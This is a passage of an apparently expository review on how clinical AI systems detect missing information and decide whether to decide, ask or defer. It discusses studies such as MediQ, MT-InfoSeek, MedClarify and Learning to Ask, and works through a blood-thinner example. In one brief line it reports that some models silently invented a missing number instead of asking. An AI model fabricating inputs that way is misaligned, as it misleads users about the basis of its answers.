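Newer studies have compared clinicians with models that use far more than nine inputs. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested five neural networks that read chest X-rays, along with radiologists' reports on the same images. It calculated how well someone could predict the diagnosis by making the best possible use of a network's output alone, and then of the output and the report together. For all five networks, the output and the report each added information that the other lacked.

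*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a similar check for when nobody knows what private facts people have. The analyst uses people's decisions as a stand-in for those facts and tests whether adding the decisions to the model's inputs improves the best achievable result. The paper's medical example used decisions that software had derived from radiology reports, so it demonstrates the method but does not show how real doctors decide.

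A richer model can also close the gap by using traces of clinicians' own judgement, as CONCERN does with nurses' checks on patients. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proves that this works when the clinician's assessment separates sick patients from healthy ones and the recorded action preserves some information from that assessment that the other inputs lack. Clinicians might have nothing to add to such a model, but it would still depend on their judgement.

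None of these studies repeats the bleeding test with a model that uses the whole record, including the notes, which might already mention the blood thinner. Hardly any two patients have identical full records, and pairing patients who are only roughly alike can make the test detect expertise that isn't there. In one simulation where the expert knew nothing extra, ExpertTest wrongly detected expertise every time when every case had to be paired. A hospital could instead pair patients who have the same predicted risk under the new model. Alur and colleagues similarly paired patients with the same Glasgow-Blatchford total, and 36 swaps raised the error while 3 lowered it.

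### When the decision changes the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the doctor's decision does not affect what happens to the patient. Suppose doctors admitted bleeding patients by tossing a coin. Some admitted patients might have a procedure for bleeding that would have stopped by itself, and the study would record an adverse outcome for them but not for similar patients who recovered at home. The decisions would seem to predict the outcomes even though they were random. Admission can also prevent a death, which would make a good decision look unnecessary.

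The bleeding study has some protection against this. Emergency doctors decided whom to admit, but a specialist usually decided who needed a procedure. The team also counted patients who went home and later returned, though it could not track those who went to a hospital outside the system.

This is harder to test in intensive care, because a doctor who expects a patient to die may recommend limiting treatment. *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, from 2004, found that a doctor's estimate of less than a 10% chance of survival predicted death after allowing for severity scores, while a nurse's estimate did not. The doctors' estimates were more predictive among patients who had not asked to limit life support, so such requests are less likely to explain the whole result. But a doctor's pessimism could still have influenced treatment in other ways.

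*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts ExpertTest to college advisers, whose job is to change students' outcomes. It tests whether advisers' actions predict later outcomes among students with the same administrative data. If they do, advisers may be using information missing from that data to choose whom to help, but the test alone cannot establish this because the help may have improved the outcomes.

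### From a decision to a question

Even a convincing result does not show that a query would work. The bleeding study used the doctors' complete decisions, which might reflect a patient's use of a blood thinner, a relative's worry and an impression the doctor could not put into words. A single question might recover only part of that information, and the person asked may answer it wrongly.

A negative result is not conclusive either, because a test on a small dataset can easily miss useful information. In simulations where the inputs were useless, ExpertTest needed about 1,200 cases for an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right 60% of the time. With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the same chance of detection.

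A hospital could test a proposed question about blood thinners directly by asking it about every bleeding patient for a few months without letting the answers influence care. Analysts would then pair patients with the same score and swap their answers instead of their doctors' decisions. If predictions were no better with the real answers than with the swapped ones, the hospital would have little reason to add the question.

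## How a system can tell that it lacks information

A hospital that tested its question about blood thinners would learn whether the answer helps on average. With each new patient, the software would still have to detect that it lacks a fact and that the fact matters. Designers often use the software's confidence to judge this, but the software can be confident without a vital fact, or still be unsure when no more facts are available.

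### Confidence and sufficiency

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. This probability depends only on the inputs the model has, but whether those inputs are enough also depends on facts outside them.

The Glasgow-Blatchford score shows how a model can make confident predictions without enough information. Suppose 1,000 patients score 0 and five of them come to harm, which matches the published risk of 0.5%. Fifty of the 1,000 take a blood thinner, including three of the five who come to harm. The risk is 6% for people on the drug and 0.2% for everyone else. A model that gives all 1,000 a risk of 0.5% is well calibrated, because its probabilities match how often the event happens, and it confidently classifies each patient as safe to send home. Its estimate is 12 times too low for the fifty on the drug, but a calibration check on the whole group would not show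 this because the average is right.

A model's prediction can be uncertain even when the model has all the available information. Suppose a woman has had cancer surgery, and her doctors have every test result that bears on whether the cancer will return. Together the results put the chance at 50%. The prediction is as uncertain as it can be, and nobody has a fact that would make it more certain. A rule that requests more tests whenever a risk is near 50%, like the one in the SepsisLab prototype, would keep requesting them for her.

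Whether a system has enough information also depends on what it has to output. If a patient has a 30% chance of a clot in the lung, a program that has to name the diagnosis needs more information. But if it only has to decide whether she should have a CT scan, it already has enough as long as her risk would stay above the threshold for a scan whatever the remaining answers were.

### Required inputs and operating limits

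The simplest way for a system to detect missing information is to compare each case with a list written when the system was designed. The list includes the inputs the system must have, like the mandatory information in a PROforma decision, and its operating limits, the conditions under which the designers expect it to work. For example, CamAPS Liberty, the insulin mode that needs no meal announcements, is not for pregnant women or children under 13. The system makes this comparison before it gives an output, and asks for any information that is missing.

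Anyone can read such a list and see what will trigger a question. But the software can check a limit only if it has the relevant fact. An insulin pump cannot detect a pregnancy, so the limit protects a pregnant woman only if she or her clinic knows about the limit and acts on it. A field can also contain an old or wrong value, such as last year's weight, and still pass the check. The list is the same for everyone, so the software will require a urea result even for a man whose other items already add up to 12.

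Some software, such as the sepsis model that labels cases "indeterminate", also checks whether a patient resembles the people in its training data. This catches unusual combinations of inputs, but the man on the blood thinner has ordinary inputs, and the data probably included many patients like him.

### Trying every plausible answer

A program can avoid needless questions by asking for a missing value only if some plausible answer would change its recommendation, as with the bleeding man's urea result.

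A program that tries one unknown at a time can miss a gap. Suppose a woman has 0 points so far, but nobody has recorded her pulse or asked whether her stool is black. A pulse of 100 or more adds one point, and so does black stool. She could go home with a total of 1 but not 2, so only both findings together would change the decision. A program that varies each item while assuming the other is normal would find no reason to ask about either. It has to try every combination, which means four here and 1,024 for ten yes-or-no unknowns.

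Someone also has to choose the range of plausible values. A very wide range makes nearly every unknown seem to matter, but a narrow one leaves out the rare values that would be most important to know about.

The check also depends on the system's rules for what each fact does. The score gives no points for a blood thinner, so a program that tried "yes" and then "no" would get the same total and treat the drug as irrelevant. Even when the rules are sound, the check shows whether an answer could change the decision but not how likely it is to do so. A system also has to consider that likelihood before it interrupts anyone.

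### Allowing for causes nobody measured

Programs that recommend treatments can also go wrong because the records lack information. Suppose hospital records show that patients who took a certain drug were 0.80 times as likely to die as those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.90). If doctors tended to give the drug to patients who looked strong, and nobody recorded how strong they looked, some or all of the apparent benefit could come from the patients' strength.

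Analysts cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, but they can calculate how much it could distort the result. If the trait is at most *a* times as common in one group as in the other, and changes the risk of death by a factor of at most *b*, it can shift the ratio by a factor of no more than

*B* = *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

The program divides the lower end of the interval by *B* and multiplies the upper end by it. If *a* and *b* are both 2, *B* is 1.33 and the interval widens to 0.53–1.20. This includes 1, which would mean the drug has no effect, so the program defers to the doctor. If *a* and *b* are both 1.25, the interval is 0.67–0.94 and the program recommends the drug.

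An ordinary confidence interval shrinks as more patients join the study, but *B* does not, because adding patients does not reduce the possible distortion from an unrecorded trait. The method therefore reflects missing information better than a confidence score does. However, *a* and *b* have to be assumed because the records cannot supply them, and in this example the recommendation would already change if both were 1.5. A cautious designer could choose values so high that the program defers on every patient.

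The widened interval doesn't identify the hidden cause either, so the program has no specific question to ask. The interval also describes an average effect, so it can exclude 1 for a drug that helps most people but would badly harm a patient who is allergic to it.

### Letting a language model judge

A language model can name a missing fact that its designers never listed, because its training text covers so many illnesses. The first systematic test of this ability, *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), turned multiple-choice medical exam questions into conversations. One program held the full patient record and answered questions from it. Another played the doctor, starting with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and at each turn it could either ask a question or choose one of the exam answers.

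Models such as GPT-4 asked questions only when the prompt offered them the option. With that option, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered immediately from the same opening facts. Li and colleagues then had the models assess their own confidence before each turn, explain the assessment in writing and repeat it several times. This improved accuracy by 22.3%, but the models still scored 10.3% lower than they did with the complete record.

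*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer, mid-sized model on the MediQ cases, giving it only the opening facts and not letting it ask questions. The model still chose the right answer in roughly 60% to 70% of cases, compared with 86% to 91% when it had the full record. A correct answer in MediQ is therefore weak evidence that a model found out what it needed to know, though this criticism rests on a single model. Good questions could still add more than 20 percentage points, so MediQ accuracy reflects both skill at asking and skill at guessing.

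### Counting the missing facts

Huang and colleagues separated the two with MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems released in August 2026. Each problem has some known facts, some unknown facts that the model can ask about, and a target, such as a diagnosis. A set of unknown facts is sufficient if learning their values, whatever they turn out to be, would leave only one possible target given the known facts. A problem lacks *k* facts when its smallest sufficient set has *k* members.

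Suppose a clinic uses this deliberately crude rule for women with sudden pelvic pain:

| Pregnancy test | Fever | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes or no | Ectopic pregnancy |
| Negative | Yes | Pelvic infection |
| Negative | No | Ovarian cyst |

When a new patient arrives, the program has no pregnancy test result for her and no record of whether she has a fever. The test result alone is not a sufficient set, because a negative result leaves two diagnoses possible. Fever alone is not sufficient either, because an ectopic pregnancy is possible with or without a fever. The two facts together always settle the diagnosis, so *k* is 2. Her job is also unknown, but it doesn't affect *k* because the rule never uses it.

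*k* is the number of facts needed in the worst case. If the program asks for the pregnancy test result first and the result is positive, one fact is enough, but if it asks about fever first, it will always need the second fact too.

The definition requires a complete list of the unknowns, and rules that determine the answer once those unknowns are filled in. Medicine seldom provides either, since most findings only make a diagnosis more or less likely. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their problems always have a sufficient set, whereas in practice some gaps cannot be closed with any available evidence. They also treat every question as equally burdensome. The definition still offers a way to check whether a model had gathered enough information, regardless of the answer it then gave.

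### Stopping too early

The most precise results come from logic puzzles with rules such as "if Alice is plain and proud, she is smart". In one test, models estimated how many facts were missing, choosing from 0 to 4 or "not sure". In another, they requested one fact at a time and chose when to answer.

| Facts missing (*k*) | Estimated *k* correctly, average of 17 models and variants | GPT-5 gathered enough | Gemini 3 Flash gathered enough | Qwen3-30B gathered enough |
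|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 100% | 94.5% | 71% |
| 2 | 42% | 97.5% | 60.3% | 49% |
| 3 | 24% | 95.5% | 40.5% | 27.5% |

The models nearly always detected that something was missing, and chose 0 as the number of missing facts for only 0.6% of the puzzles. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified exactly the right pair in more than 40% of these puzzles.

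GPT-5 estimated *k* better than any other model when one fact was missing (93.5% correct). When three were missing, its estimates were about average, and about a quarter were correct. It still usually gathered enough information by continuing to ask. A system may therefore not need to estimate how much is missing if it checks again after each answer. However, when three facts were missing, GPT-5 asked 4.7 questions on average, and in 82% of those puzzles it kept asking after it had enough information. Extra questions do no harm in a logic puzzle, but in clinical use a nurse would have to answer them.

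Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite fault: it stopped asking too early. With three facts missing, it asked 2.8 questions on average and had enough information in 40.5% of the puzzles, though 67.5% of its answers were correct. Every answer was either true or false, so a model that had enough information equally often and guessed the rest would have scored about 70%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how often the model answered without the facts it needed.

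In another experiment, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer that a model gave before it had asked three questions. This raised the share of puzzles in which Qwen3-30B gathered enough information from 27.5% to 53%, so the model could often find useful questions but had been answering too soon. GPT-5-mini, which already did well, hardly changed. A clinic couldn't use this method directly, because it would have to know *k* for each patient.

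Whether a model gathered enough information had almost no connection with general remarks in its written reasoning that more was needed. Models did better when they named the particular missing facts in their reasoning. A chatbot that ends every reply by warning that it may not have the full picture therefore gives little sign that it knows what to ask.

### Questions in the wrong order

MT-InfoSeek also contains clinical cases, which Huang and colleagues built from 59 diagnostic pathways in textbooks and guidelines. A pathway is a branching series of questions that ends in a diagnosis or a next step. For pelvic pain, an early question is whether the pain is acute or chronic, and the answer determines which examination should follow. The team hid the last one to four facts on each path and added irrelevant items that a model could ask about by mistake. Another language model answered the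 questions.

With ten sets of irrelevant items, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 75% when one fact was missing to 66% when four were. Gemini 3 Flash, which had stopped early in the puzzles, was the most accurate model here, though its accuracy also fell, from 86% to 78%. A model's performance on abstract puzzles may therefore be a weak predictor of how well it questions a patient.

The order of the questions was associated with accuracy even when a model obtained every fact. These are GPT-5-mini's results with three facts missing:

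| | Right order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Obtained all three facts | 82% correct (61 cases) | 62% correct (60 cases) |
| Missed at least one | 53% correct (210 cases) | 26% correct (31 cases) |

The table shows that GPT-5-mini obtained all three facts in only about a third of the cases. It does not prove that the order of the questions caused the errors, because an unfamiliar illness could make a model both ask in a strange order and misread the answers. Some of the groups are also small.

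When Huang and colleagues gave the models all 59 pathways, GPT-5-mini's accuracy with three facts missing rose from 56% to 88%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, rose from 32% to 78%, higher than GPT-5 without the pathways (67%). This was an easy version of the task because the pathways used the same wording as the cases. Even so, the results favour giving a model a written list of what to find out over relying on it to identify what is missing.

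A manual check of 200 of the simulated answers found clear errors in 7%. Models stronger than GPT-5 have since come out, and they may do better on all of these tests.

### Asking often and knowing when to ask

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) used 469 published patient cases to test whether asking more questions can make up for a model's poor judgement. It first measured how much each kind of information mattered to a model that could not ask questions. Hiding the laboratory results lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, while hiding the past medical history lowered it by only 1.1.

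They then compared two programs that could question a simulated patient. The simpler one asked whatever questions the language model generated. The other, MedClarify, keeps a list of possible diagnoses with a probability for each. It drafts questions whose answers would support one diagnosis and count against another, calculates how each possible answer would change the probabilities, and asks the question that should reduce the uncertainty most.

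| Hidden from the program | Gain from simple questions | Gain from MedClarify's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results only | 1.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Imaging results only | 0.9 points | 23.7 points |
| All six kinds of information | 21.2 points | 26.9 points |

The gains are relative to a model that asked no questions. The first two rows cover one of the three sets of cases, and the last row covers all three. Nearly any sensible question helped when the program had almost no information. When one kind of information was missing, the program had to identify which kind, and the simple version seldom did.

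The simple program was also overconfident. Wong and colleagues found an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy of 37 percentage points for the simple program and 16 for MedClarify. A rule that ended the questions once confidence was high would often have stopped the simple program at a wrong diagnosis.

These results come mainly from Llama 3.3, an older open model. With GPT-5.1 and all the information hidden, MedClarify led the simple program by only 1 to 2 points, so choosing questions carefully may matter less as models improve. Both programs also asked many questions, averaging about 9 a case for MedClarify and almost 10 for the simple program.

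Neither comparison tests whether a program can tell when not to ask a question. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the MT-InfoSeek team), a study outside medicine, tested this with a mix of vague and complete everyday instructions. An assistant should ask about the vague ones and carry out the complete ones. If 70 of 100 instructions were vague, an assistant that always asked would catch every vague one but be right about whether to ask only 70% of the time. In the experiment, methods that asked about a similar share of the vague instructions differed considerably in how often they were right across all the instructions.

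CLEAT trains a small language model by running the same conversation with and without a question and comparing how well the task turns out. The trained model asked a question in response to 86% of the vague instructions and made the right choice on 84% of all instructions, compared with 66% before training. The users were simulated, and nobody has shown that this training would work with patients.

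Comparing outcomes matters because an informative answer can be useless. Huang and colleagues give a mathematical example that amounts to predicting a coin toss when you can first learn the result of either the coin or a many-sided die. The die provides more information in the technical sense, because it has more possible results, but only the coin's result helps with the prediction. When the team chose practice questions by how much information they provided instead of how they affected the outcome, the model did worse in two of six settings than with no such guidance. One possible reason is that the extra questions used up turns the model needed for the task.

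### A fact nobody thought to list

Suppose the man with the bleeding gut lives on an island and the last ferry home is about to leave. A score of 1 means that he can go home, but that advice assumes he can come back quickly if the bleeding restarts, which the score does not take into account. A system that checks only for missing required inputs and for listed unknowns that could change the decision would not ask about the ferry, because no required input is missing and no plausible value of any listed unknown would keep him in hospital.

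A man who lives across the road from the hospital could have the same nine values. Any check that uses only those values, however sophisticated, must give the same result for both men, so it will raise a warning for both or for neither.

A system can't tell from recorded inputs and past outcomes whether it is missing a fact or the outcomes were due to chance. If 50 of 1,000 patients with identical inputs bleed again, each of the 1,000 may have had a 5% risk. Or those 50 may have had an unrecorded condition that made bleeding certain, while the other 950 were never in danger. The records would look the same in both cases. The test that swapped doctors' decisions between matching patients could detect missing information because those decisions reflected information outside the inputs. But it showed only that doctors had used extra information across the group as a whole, not what that information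 was or which patients it applied to.

A language model can reduce the number of things that nobody thinks to ask about. It may well ask every bleeding patient about blood thinners, and a good one might ask how far away they live. But these questions would come from training text about other patients, since nothing in this man's inputs points to a ferry. The model will still miss some obstacles, and asking each patient about every possible one would take too long.

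A model may fail to ask for information without showing any sign of it. Huang and colleagues point out in the MT-InfoSeek paper that an ambiguous request contains its competing meanings, but nothing in a request shows that a fact is missing, and a model can silently assume a value for it. In one CLEAT example, the researchers removed a necessary number from an arithmetic problem. The CLEAT model asked for the number, while two models with other training made one up and carried on.

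The user therefore needs a way to add a fact without waiting for a question. Insulin pumps provide this through the meal screen, which people can open whenever they are about to eat. Most tests of medical language models don't let the patient volunteer information. In MedClarify's simulation, the patient could reveal only one piece of information per question, but Wong and colleagues note that real patients often offer more, some of it relevant and some distracting.

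People may not volunteer the missing information, because they rarely know what the software lacks. The man has no reason to mention the ferry if he assumes the hospital has taken his address into account. A display that lists the nine items behind the score would help, because the doctor could see that the score covers neither where the man lives nor what tablets he takes.

The software also needs a rule for facts it cannot use. For example, the score cannot add points for a ferry journey, so typing it into a comment box would not change the advice that the patient is safe to go home. When the doctor enters such a comment, the software should withdraw that advice and leave the decision to her.

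## Choosing between deciding, handing over and asking

Software that cannot use a fact, such as the time of the last ferry, can only leave the decision to the doctor. A system that can use the missing fact can decide without it, hand the case over, or ask for the fact and then decide. Most research has compared deciding with handing over and left out asking.

### What learning to defer minimises

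Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In this approach, a selector either accepts a model's prediction or passes the case to a person. Unlike older systems that could decline a case, learning to defer takes into account how well the person would handle it.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, write the loss for one case as

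loss = [model wrong] × [system decides] + (*α* × [person wrong] + *δ*) × [system hands over]

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if it is false. If the system decides, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If it hands over, a mistake by the person costs *α*, a number between 0 and 1, and the handover itself costs *δ* whether or not the person is right. Most studies set *α* to 1 and *δ* to 0, so the person's mistakes count as much as the model's and the person's time is free.

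Training should find the model and selector with the lowest average loss, but a computer can't minimise this loss directly. A small adjustment to the model usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so it doesn't show which change would reduce the loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced this loss with a smooth one and proved that minimising the smooth loss also minimises the original, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

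The best selector hands a case over when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's expected loss plus the loss from involving them. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these are not always the cases where the model is most uncertain. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a handover adds 0.05. On a blurred X-ray, the model has a 40% chance of being wrong and the radiologist 45%, so the system should keep the case. On a clearer one, the model has a 15% chance of being wrong and the radiologist 3%, so the system should hand it over.

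The rule is simpler if the person is always right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that the system should then act only when its confidence is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of the person's time to the cost of an error. If an error costs ten times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 90%. A model that overstates its confidence by 10 percentage points will then act when its actual chance of being right is only 80%.

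Most studies of learning to defer have used simulated human decisions. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used radiologists' actual readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists alone 91.9%. A selector that chose between them did no better than the AI. When the selector could also choose to show the radiologist the AI's output before the radiologist decided, accuracy rose to 97.5%, compared with 92.3% when radiologists saw the output every time.

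The selector reached 97.5% even when its only input was the name of the condition, such as "fracture", so a fixed list of who reads which condition would have done as well. The team also pooled the radiologists' readings into one, so the result might not hold for any single radiologist.

### Two half-answers

Deferral uses either the model's answer or the person's, which wastes information when each has facts the other lacks. Pugnana and colleagues show this with an artificial problem, which can be restated using four equally likely diagnoses, each determined by two yes-or-no facts. The model has one fact, perhaps from the vital signs, and the doctor has the other from talking to the patient.

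| | Doctor's fact is "no" | Doctor's fact is "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's fact is "no" | A | B |
| Machine's fact is "yes" | C | D |

If the machine's fact is "no", it has to guess between diagnoses A and B. If the doctor's fact is "no", she has to guess between A and C. Each is right half the time, and so is a selector that picks one of their guesses, whereas a model that has both facts is always right.

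Pugnana and colleagues state that no selector can be right more than half the time here, but this depends on their assumption that the doctor and the machine both guess at random. Suppose the doctor always assumes that the machine's fact is "no". She is then right whenever it is "no", so a selector could use her answer in those cases and the machine's guess in the rest. It would be right three-quarters of the time, which is still worse than combining the facts.

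Even a wrong diagnosis from the doctor can give a model the information it needs to find the right one. Suppose both facts are "no" and she guesses C. She would guess C only if her own fact were "no", so a model given her guess and the machine's fact can infer that the diagnosis is A, whereas a system that deferred to her would accept C.

### Learning to Ask

Pugnana and colleagues call their alternative Learning to Ask. It has an ordinary model that uses only the system's inputs, an enriched model that also uses what a person supplies, and a selector that chooses between them before anyone has been consulted. The loss for one case is

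loss = [ordinary model wrong] × [no question] + [enriched model wrong] × [question asked]

The person might supply a diagnosis, a degree of certainty, a single finding or a whole report. If the enriched model just repeats the person's diagnosis, the method amounts to deferral. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar had already combined people's answers with a model's in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020). According to Pugnana and colleagues, that work used only the person's prediction and set no explicit limit on the number of questions.

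The limit matters because staff can answer only so many. Let *β* be the largest share of patients the system may ask about. For each patient, let *Δ* be the expected loss with the ordinary model minus the expected loss with the enriched one. Pugnana and colleagues prove that the best selector asks when

*Δ* > *τ*

where *τ* is the lowest threshold, never below zero, that keeps the system within its budget. Suppose that for ten patients *Δ* is 0.36, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and six zeros. With a budget of 20%, the threshold is 0.12 and the system asks about the two patients above it. With a budget of 60%, the threshold is zero and the system asks about only four, because a question about any of the others would achieve nothing.

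The theorem takes both models as given and assumes that the selector knows the true expected losses, which a real system has to estimate. It also covers only one fixed kind of question, and Pugnana and colleagues leave the choice of what to ask for future work.

Their first experiment used artificial data, with two facts visible to the machine and two others to a simulated expert. When the system asked about every case, the enriched model was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the expert. Training the three parts together beat deferral at every limit on how often the system could consult the expert. Training the enriched model first did worse than deferral when that limit was 30% of cases or lower. This training included no penalty for asking questions, so the selector relied too much on the enriched model and the ordinary one learned poorly.

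The second experiment used about 4,400 chest X-rays, which the system had to classify as healthy or not. At least three physicians had read each image for four conditions, and the team simulated an expert from their votes. When the expert supplied only "healthy" or "not healthy", Learning to Ask did no better than deferral, and neither did much better than the expert alone. When the enriched model received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, it was up to 5 percentage points more accurate than deferral.

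The system achieved that gain when it asked physicians about 90% of the images, and each answer drew on several physicians. A hospital with that much radiologist time would have little need for the system. The physicians also saw the same image as the machine, so the experiment gives little evidence of the value of a fact that only the person has.

### What one question is worth

Whether the patient takes a blood thinner is such a fact, and the value of knowing it is easy to calculate given the numbers. The numbers here are invented. One bleeding patient in five takes a blood thinner. The risk of a bad outcome is 30% for patients on the drug and 5% for the rest. The loss is 10 for sending home a patient who then has a bad outcome, 1 for admitting a patient who didn't need it, and 0 for a correct decision.

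Among 1,000 such patients, 200 take the drug. A bad outcome occurs in 60 of these 200 and in 40 of the other 800, for a total of 100. The table shows the loss for each group if the hospital treats everyone in that group the same way.

| Group | Patients | Bad outcomes | Loss if all go home | Loss if all are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Truthful "yes" | 200 | 60 | 600 | 140 |
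| Truthful "no" | 800 | 40 | 400 | 760 |
| "Yes", with one answer in ten wrong | 260 | 58 | 580 | 202 |
| "No", with one answer in ten wrong | 740 | 42 | 420 | 698 |

Without the question, the hospital's best choice is to admit everyone, which leads to 900 needless admissions, or an expected loss of 0.90 per patient. If everyone answers truthfully, it should admit the patients who say "yes", at a loss of 140, and send home those who say "no", at a loss of 400, for a total of 540, or 0.54 per patient. The question is therefore worth 0.90 − 0.54 = 0.36 per patient.

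Now suppose one answer in ten is wrong, whether or not the patient is on the drug. Of the 200 patients on the drug, 180 say "yes" and 20 say "no". Of the other 800, 80 say "yes" and 720 say "no". The "yes" group has 260 patients and 54 + 4 = 58 bad outcomes, so admitting them all gives a loss of 202. The "no" group has 740 patients and 6 + 36 = 42 bad outcomes, so sending them all home gives a loss of 420. The total loss is 622, or about 0.62 per patient. The question is therefore worth about 0.28 per patient.

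The question is worth asking only if it costs less than that value. If a needless admission costs the hospital £1,000, the limit is about £280 per patient, or £360 if every answer is truthful. A few seconds of a nurse's time cost far less than either amount.

This value is an upper limit, because *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the largest possible reduction in expected loss, which assumes the decision-maker makes the best use of the information. If the hospital kept admitting everybody whatever the answer, asking the question would have no value.

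### How wrong can the answers be?

In this example, if a share *e* of the answers is wrong, the question is worth

0.36 − 0.82*e*

This reaches zero at an error rate of about 44%. Above that rate, so many patients on the drug say "no" that the hospital should admit the "no" group too, and the answer no longer affects who is admitted.

A wrong "no" does about five times as much harm as a wrong "yes". If a patient on the drug says "no", they go home instead of being admitted, and the expected loss rises from 0.70 to 3.00. If a patient who isn't on the drug says "yes", the expected loss rises only from 0.50 to 0.95. So if staff have time to check only some answers against the patient's tablets, they should check the "no" answers.

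A system can do better still if the errors follow a pattern. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts look poor but become useful once someone subtracts the bias. Similarly, a doctor who always puts the chance of survival 10 points too high still supplies useful estimates.

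Their method learns how to correct each expert's answers while deciding which experts to consult. A good expert can look useless while the correction is still poor, and if the system then stops consulting that expert, it never gets the data to improve the correction. When the method estimates how useful an answer would be, it therefore allows for the fact that the correction is still being learned. On four sets of artificial and weather data, it had a lower average cost than seven methods that used the answers uncorrected. As the fee for consulting rose fifty-fold, the share of cases in which it consulted anyone fell from 96% to 0.1%.

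The method requires that the true outcome become known after every prediction and that consulting an expert not change that outcome. These conditions hold for weather but often fail in medicine. A hospital may wait weeks to learn how a patient did, and a doctor may treat a patient differently after answering a worrying question, which could change the outcome.

### Asking compared with handing over

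The blood thinner example can also include handing over. Suppose asking costs 0.02 per patient. A full assessment by a doctor costs 0.30, but she can look at the tablets as well as ask about them, so she always learns the truth.

| Option | Expected loss from the decision | Cost of the person's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide without asking | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Ask, with one answer in ten wrong | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
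| Hand over to the doctor | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

Asking is best here because one missing fact accounts for most of the avoidable loss. But a doctor may know more than she can convey by answering one question. If her other observations brought her expected loss below about 0.34, handing over would be better despite the greater burden.

### Where the numbers come from

A hospital would have to estimate all these figures, and its records may not contain the data it needs. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that learning to defer requires a human prediction for every training case, which is often unfeasible. Learning when to ask can be harder, because old records show whom doctors admitted but not how patients would have answered a question nobody asked them. The trial period suggested earlier, in which every bleeding patient is asked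 the question, would supply those answers, but in many cases asking would turn out to be useless.

People also change jobs. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, note that earlier systems assumed a known expert and needed retraining if that expert changed. Their system adapts to a new person from a small set of that person's past answers. A hospital would still have to collect those answers for each new doctor, and a patient in an emergency department usually has no such history.

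A deployed system also gets feedback on only a biased sample of its mistakes. In the setting of *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a completed expert review shows whether a language model's response was correct, but the system gets no such feedback when it accepts a response without review. A system that rarely consults anyone may therefore keep underestimating the benefit of doing so.

### A question costs more on a busy night

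The example gives each question a fixed penalty of 0.02. In practice, the right penalty depends on what else the person could be doing. The threshold *τ* in Learning to Ask partly reflects this, because it rises when staff can answer fewer questions. But it's an average over many patients, so it doesn't rise when three ambulances arrive at once.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several software agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent can keep searching for the fact it needs or ask the person. An unnecessary question may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer. Once an agent has finished its other work, its best policy is to search again or ask depending on how the number of failed searches compares with two thresholds.

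An agent can also keep searching after it asks a question, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer before the person responds. For example, a program that had asked a ward nurse about a patient's blood thinner could cancel the question when the pharmacy's list arrived. Agents with more work to do in the meantime may ask sooner, since they lose less time by waiting, and this increases the demands on the person.

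Handing over cases can also make the person less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who improve as they warm up and then tire. One starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50% as cases accumulate. A selector with a fixed threshold would send this expert the same difficult case at the start or end of a shift. The paper's selector counts the cases it has handed over, and it was more accurate than earlier methods that ignored fatigue. However, the simulated fatigue followed a formula that did not allow for recovery during a session, whereas real doctors take breaks.

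When treatment has several steps, the system must also decide when to hand over. In *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) compare handing over now with letting the software act now and perhaps handing over later. Their system hands over now if waiting is likely enough to lead to a worse result, even after subtracting a penalty for using the expert's time. They leave the size of the penalty to specialists in the field, but suggest making it lower in critical care than in chronic illness so that the system hands over more readily. The same reasoning applies to questions, since an answer about a drug allergy is most useful before the first dose.

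### Cases a person should decide

Someone also has to judge how bad each mistake is, and that value judgement determines whether the question is worth asking. In the blood thinner example, a missed bad outcome was ten times as bad as a needless admission. If it were only twice as bad, the best choice would be to send everyone home, even patients on the drug, and if it were 20 times as bad, the best choice would be to admit everyone. Asking about the drug can improve the decision only when the ratio is between about 2.3 and 19.

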